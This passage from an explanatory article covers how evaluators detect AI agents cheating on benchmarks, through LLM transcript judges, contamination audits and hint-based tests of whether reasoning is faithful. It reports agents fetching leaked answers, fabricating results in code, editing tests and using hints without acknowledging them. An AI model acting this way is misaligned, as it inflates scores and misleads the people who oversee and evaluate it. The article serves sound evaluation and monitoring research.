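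A language model can take context into account. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a judge prompt that contains the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Three models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections with an average rating of at least 5.

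Early versions of the judges made mistakes that better information largely fixed. They struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded, and they flagged legitimate solutions as unintended until CAISI gave them the official ones. Clearer rules in the agent's own prompt also reduced false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends telling the judge that its job is to grade and marking where the transcript begins and ends, presumably so that it doesn't follow instructions meant for the agent. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three models as judges and found that the choice of model matters too.

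People usually check only the runs that a judge has flagged. This measures the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, but not how many cases it missed. Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 20 of 2,000 runs exploit a leak, and a judge catches 18 of them but also flags 2% of the honest runs, or about 40. More than two thirds of its flags are then wrong. If half the runs exploited the leak, about 98% of the same judge's flags would be right.

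Measuring how much cheating a judge misses requires cases where the truth is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its judge on cheating that people had already found (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). But people may find mostly the obvious cases, which a judge would also catch. Impossible tasks might work better, because every pass is an exploit and researchers could count how many a judge flags. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating, according to CAISI's *Background* page.

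### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, at a cost of about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 judge 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. The paper's abstract mentions agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task".

Transcripts from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, showed eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer, either in the benchmark's dataset or in a research paper. That is about 2% of the roughly 396 runs, which covered 12 model configurations on 33 questions.

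Agents that found the answer didn't always use it. In one of the paper's three examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset and carried on without it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a paper's summary and decided to solve the task itself. For the third, the paper says only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised the dataset as a benchmark for AI agents. The eight cases therefore count exposures, whether or not the agents copied the answers. Even if they had copied all eight, the average score over the 12 configurations would have risen by at most about 2 points. One configuration could have gained more, since each question is worth 3 points.

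Kapoor and colleagues report "multiple instances" of a different shortcut on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, in which agents wrote plausible results directly into their code. DeepSeek V3, for example, added made-up values after it ran into errors on a CORE-Bench task.

They also measured the judge's precision, but not for cheating.

| Benchmark | What the judge looked for | Flags checked | Precision |
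|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Instruction violations | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Agents verifying their own work | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | Errors in following instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

These figures may not apply to leaked answers, which are much rarer. On AssistantBench, the judge flagged instruction violations in 67% of failed attempts and 45% of successful ones, so even an unreliable judge would often have been right. The researchers didn't measure how often the judge missed problems, because checking for misses in long transcripts is much harder.

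Kapoor and colleagues' most consequential discovery was a leak that no agent had looked for. The official few-shot agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples into its prompt, and the example file contained tasks from the test. They had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before they noticed, and they discarded the results. Comparing the example file with the test tasks would have caught the leak before the first run. They would have had to rerun the agent with examples that weren't in the test to learn how much the leak had raised the scores.

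### Solution contamination

CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information beyond what the designers intended and what it would have in the real situation. The term covers leaks in the task files and on the web. CAISI's judges searched old evaluation logs, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | What the agent used | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
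| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Online walkthroughs or the secret answer itself | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | A newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | o3: 2 |

The two SWE-bench cases could have raised o3's score by at most 0.4 points. A few cases matter more on Cybench, where each challenge is worth 2.5 points. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file, a leak that blocking the web wouldn't stop. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in some SWE-bench repositories, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

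Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench, but the grader restores those files before scoring. A count of attempts is therefore evidence of how agents behave, but it can't be used to correct their scores.

NIST's summary of the recommendations is to review transcripts, close loopholes and state clear rules, and standardise what agents may do on each benchmark. The full write-up also suggests using tests that the agent can't see and having designers supply intended solutions that judges can read, perhaps only on request. It also recommends sharing transcripts. Public SWE-bench logs let other people work out how much a leak in the repositories' version history had affected the leaderboard.

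When evaluators find a run that broke the rules, CAISI suggests discarding it, or marking it as a failure automatically if the problem is common. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, discarding those runs leaves the easier tasks and inflates the score. Marking them as failures may make the score too low, because the agent might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Evaluators can avoid both problems by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks.

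### Cues that agents use without mentioning them

When an agent fetches a leaked answer, the transcript shows the tool call, but there is no similar record of an agent using a cue in the prompt, because it receives the cue in every run. The only sign that the cue mattered may be in the reasoning text, the written steps that many models produce before they answer.

Researchers test whether reasoning text is reliable by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as patterns in the positions of the correct answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned them.

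Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

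Young ran a similar test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. He classified the reasoning twice, once using a keyword filter, with three model judges for whatever it didn't catch, and once using Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

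| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, filter and judges | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor chose this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| It is in an answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
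| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The metadata hint most resembles an accidental benchmark leak, and by either method the models failed to acknowledge it in at least 30% of cases. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young examines the disagreement between the methods in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). With the professor hint, the filter and judges counted 883 acknowledgements that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 2 that they rejected. The filter counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another. Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

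This also makes results from different studies hard to compare. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Anthropic reported. But Young's hints were more explicit, his judging criteria were different, and the model may have been updated.

Some of the switches may have happened by chance. Only about 11% of runs with the "earlier conversation" hint counted as influenced. If 2% of answers would have switched to the target anyway, almost a fifth of those cases would be chance switches, and the model would have had no influence to acknowledge. Correcting for this would raise the 35.5% acknowledgment rate to about 43%. Running the questions twice without hints would measure the actual rate of chance switches.

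A more serious problem for benchmarks is that leaked answers are usually correct, while Young's hints were wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, tests with wrong hints greatly overstate how much reasoning text reveals about leaks.

Researchers also need access to the models' reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's test mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. Some may instead have answered briefly because the prompt asked them to select one option.

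AISI's results cover more recent agents, but they come from ordinary cybersecurity evaluations, so they don't give comparable acknowledgement rates. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The models often didn't discuss the cheating action in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to write, rarely produced any reasoning for that step. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI could still detect the attempts because the transcripts included the actions.

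A cue that the agent never mentions may still leave indirect evidence. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to exploit correct hints, then tested whether a monitor could detect this from the hinted run alone. Reading the reasoning helped the monitor on maths problems, where the written steps sometimes led to a different number from the final answer. It helped less on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. An agent in the river task could leave evidence like that in the maths problems if, for example, its code printed 18.8 and it then submitted 7.4.

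### One leaked file, four possible results

Suppose the river repository contains a forgotten file, expected.json, with the answer 7.4. Researchers run the agent 20 times with the file and 20 times without it. They then check the transcripts of the runs with the file to see whether the agent opened it.

| | Passes fall from 18 to 6 without the file | Passes fall from 18 to 17 without the file |
|---|---|---|
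| **The agent opened the file** | The score probably depended on the leak | The agent saw the answer but could usually pass without this file |
| **The agent never opened the file** | The transcript check or the deletion probably has a fault | The file probably didn't affect the score |

If the agent opened the file and passes fell to 6, the researchers have good evidence that the leak inflated the score. The rest of the transcript should show whether the agent copied the answer or used it to check its own work, which the researchers can't tell from the scores alone.

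When the agent opened the file but removing it barely changed the number of passes, the transcripts of the runs without the file can help explain why. If they show the agent training the model and getting 7.4 by itself, the original score was about right, even if some of the original passes were copied. But the agent may instead have found the published paper online, in which case the score is still inflated, only by a different leak.

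If passes drop sharply when the file is deleted, but the transcripts don't show the agent opening it, there is reason to look for errors. The agent might have searched the whole repository and printed the file's contents that way, which a check for "opened expected.json" would miss. Or the released code might need the file to run, so deleting it broke the task. The researchers can search the tool results for the file's number, 7.4, and repeat the experiment with the file in place but a wrong number in it. If passes return to 18, deleting the file probably broke something.

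If the agent never opened the file and the score stayed about the same, the transcript is stronger evidence than the score that the file had no effect. With 20 runs per condition and a pass rate around 90%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 19 points either way, so a sizeable effect could go unnoticed in the scores alone. But if the transcripts are complete and the file's contents appear nowhere in them, the number in that file can't have influenced those runs. The agent may still have remembered the answer or found it elsewhere.

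This reasoning doesn't work for a cue in the prompt. If the designers had accidentally left 7.4 in the task description, every transcript would contain it, and the researchers would have to rely mainly on the ablation.

Agents may also behave differently from run to run. If the agent opened the file in 7 of the 20 runs, the leak can account for at most 7 passes. Comparing those 7 runs with the other 13 would be misleading, because the agent may have opened the file only when it was struggling. Kapoor and colleagues describe a better design, which they couldn't afford to use, for testing whether an error caused a failure. They would save the state of the agent and its environment at the error, correct the error, and replay the run from there. To test a leak, researchers could save the state just before the agent opens the file, then continue several times with the file and several times without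 it. Both groups would have the same history up to that point, so any difference beyond chance would come from the file.
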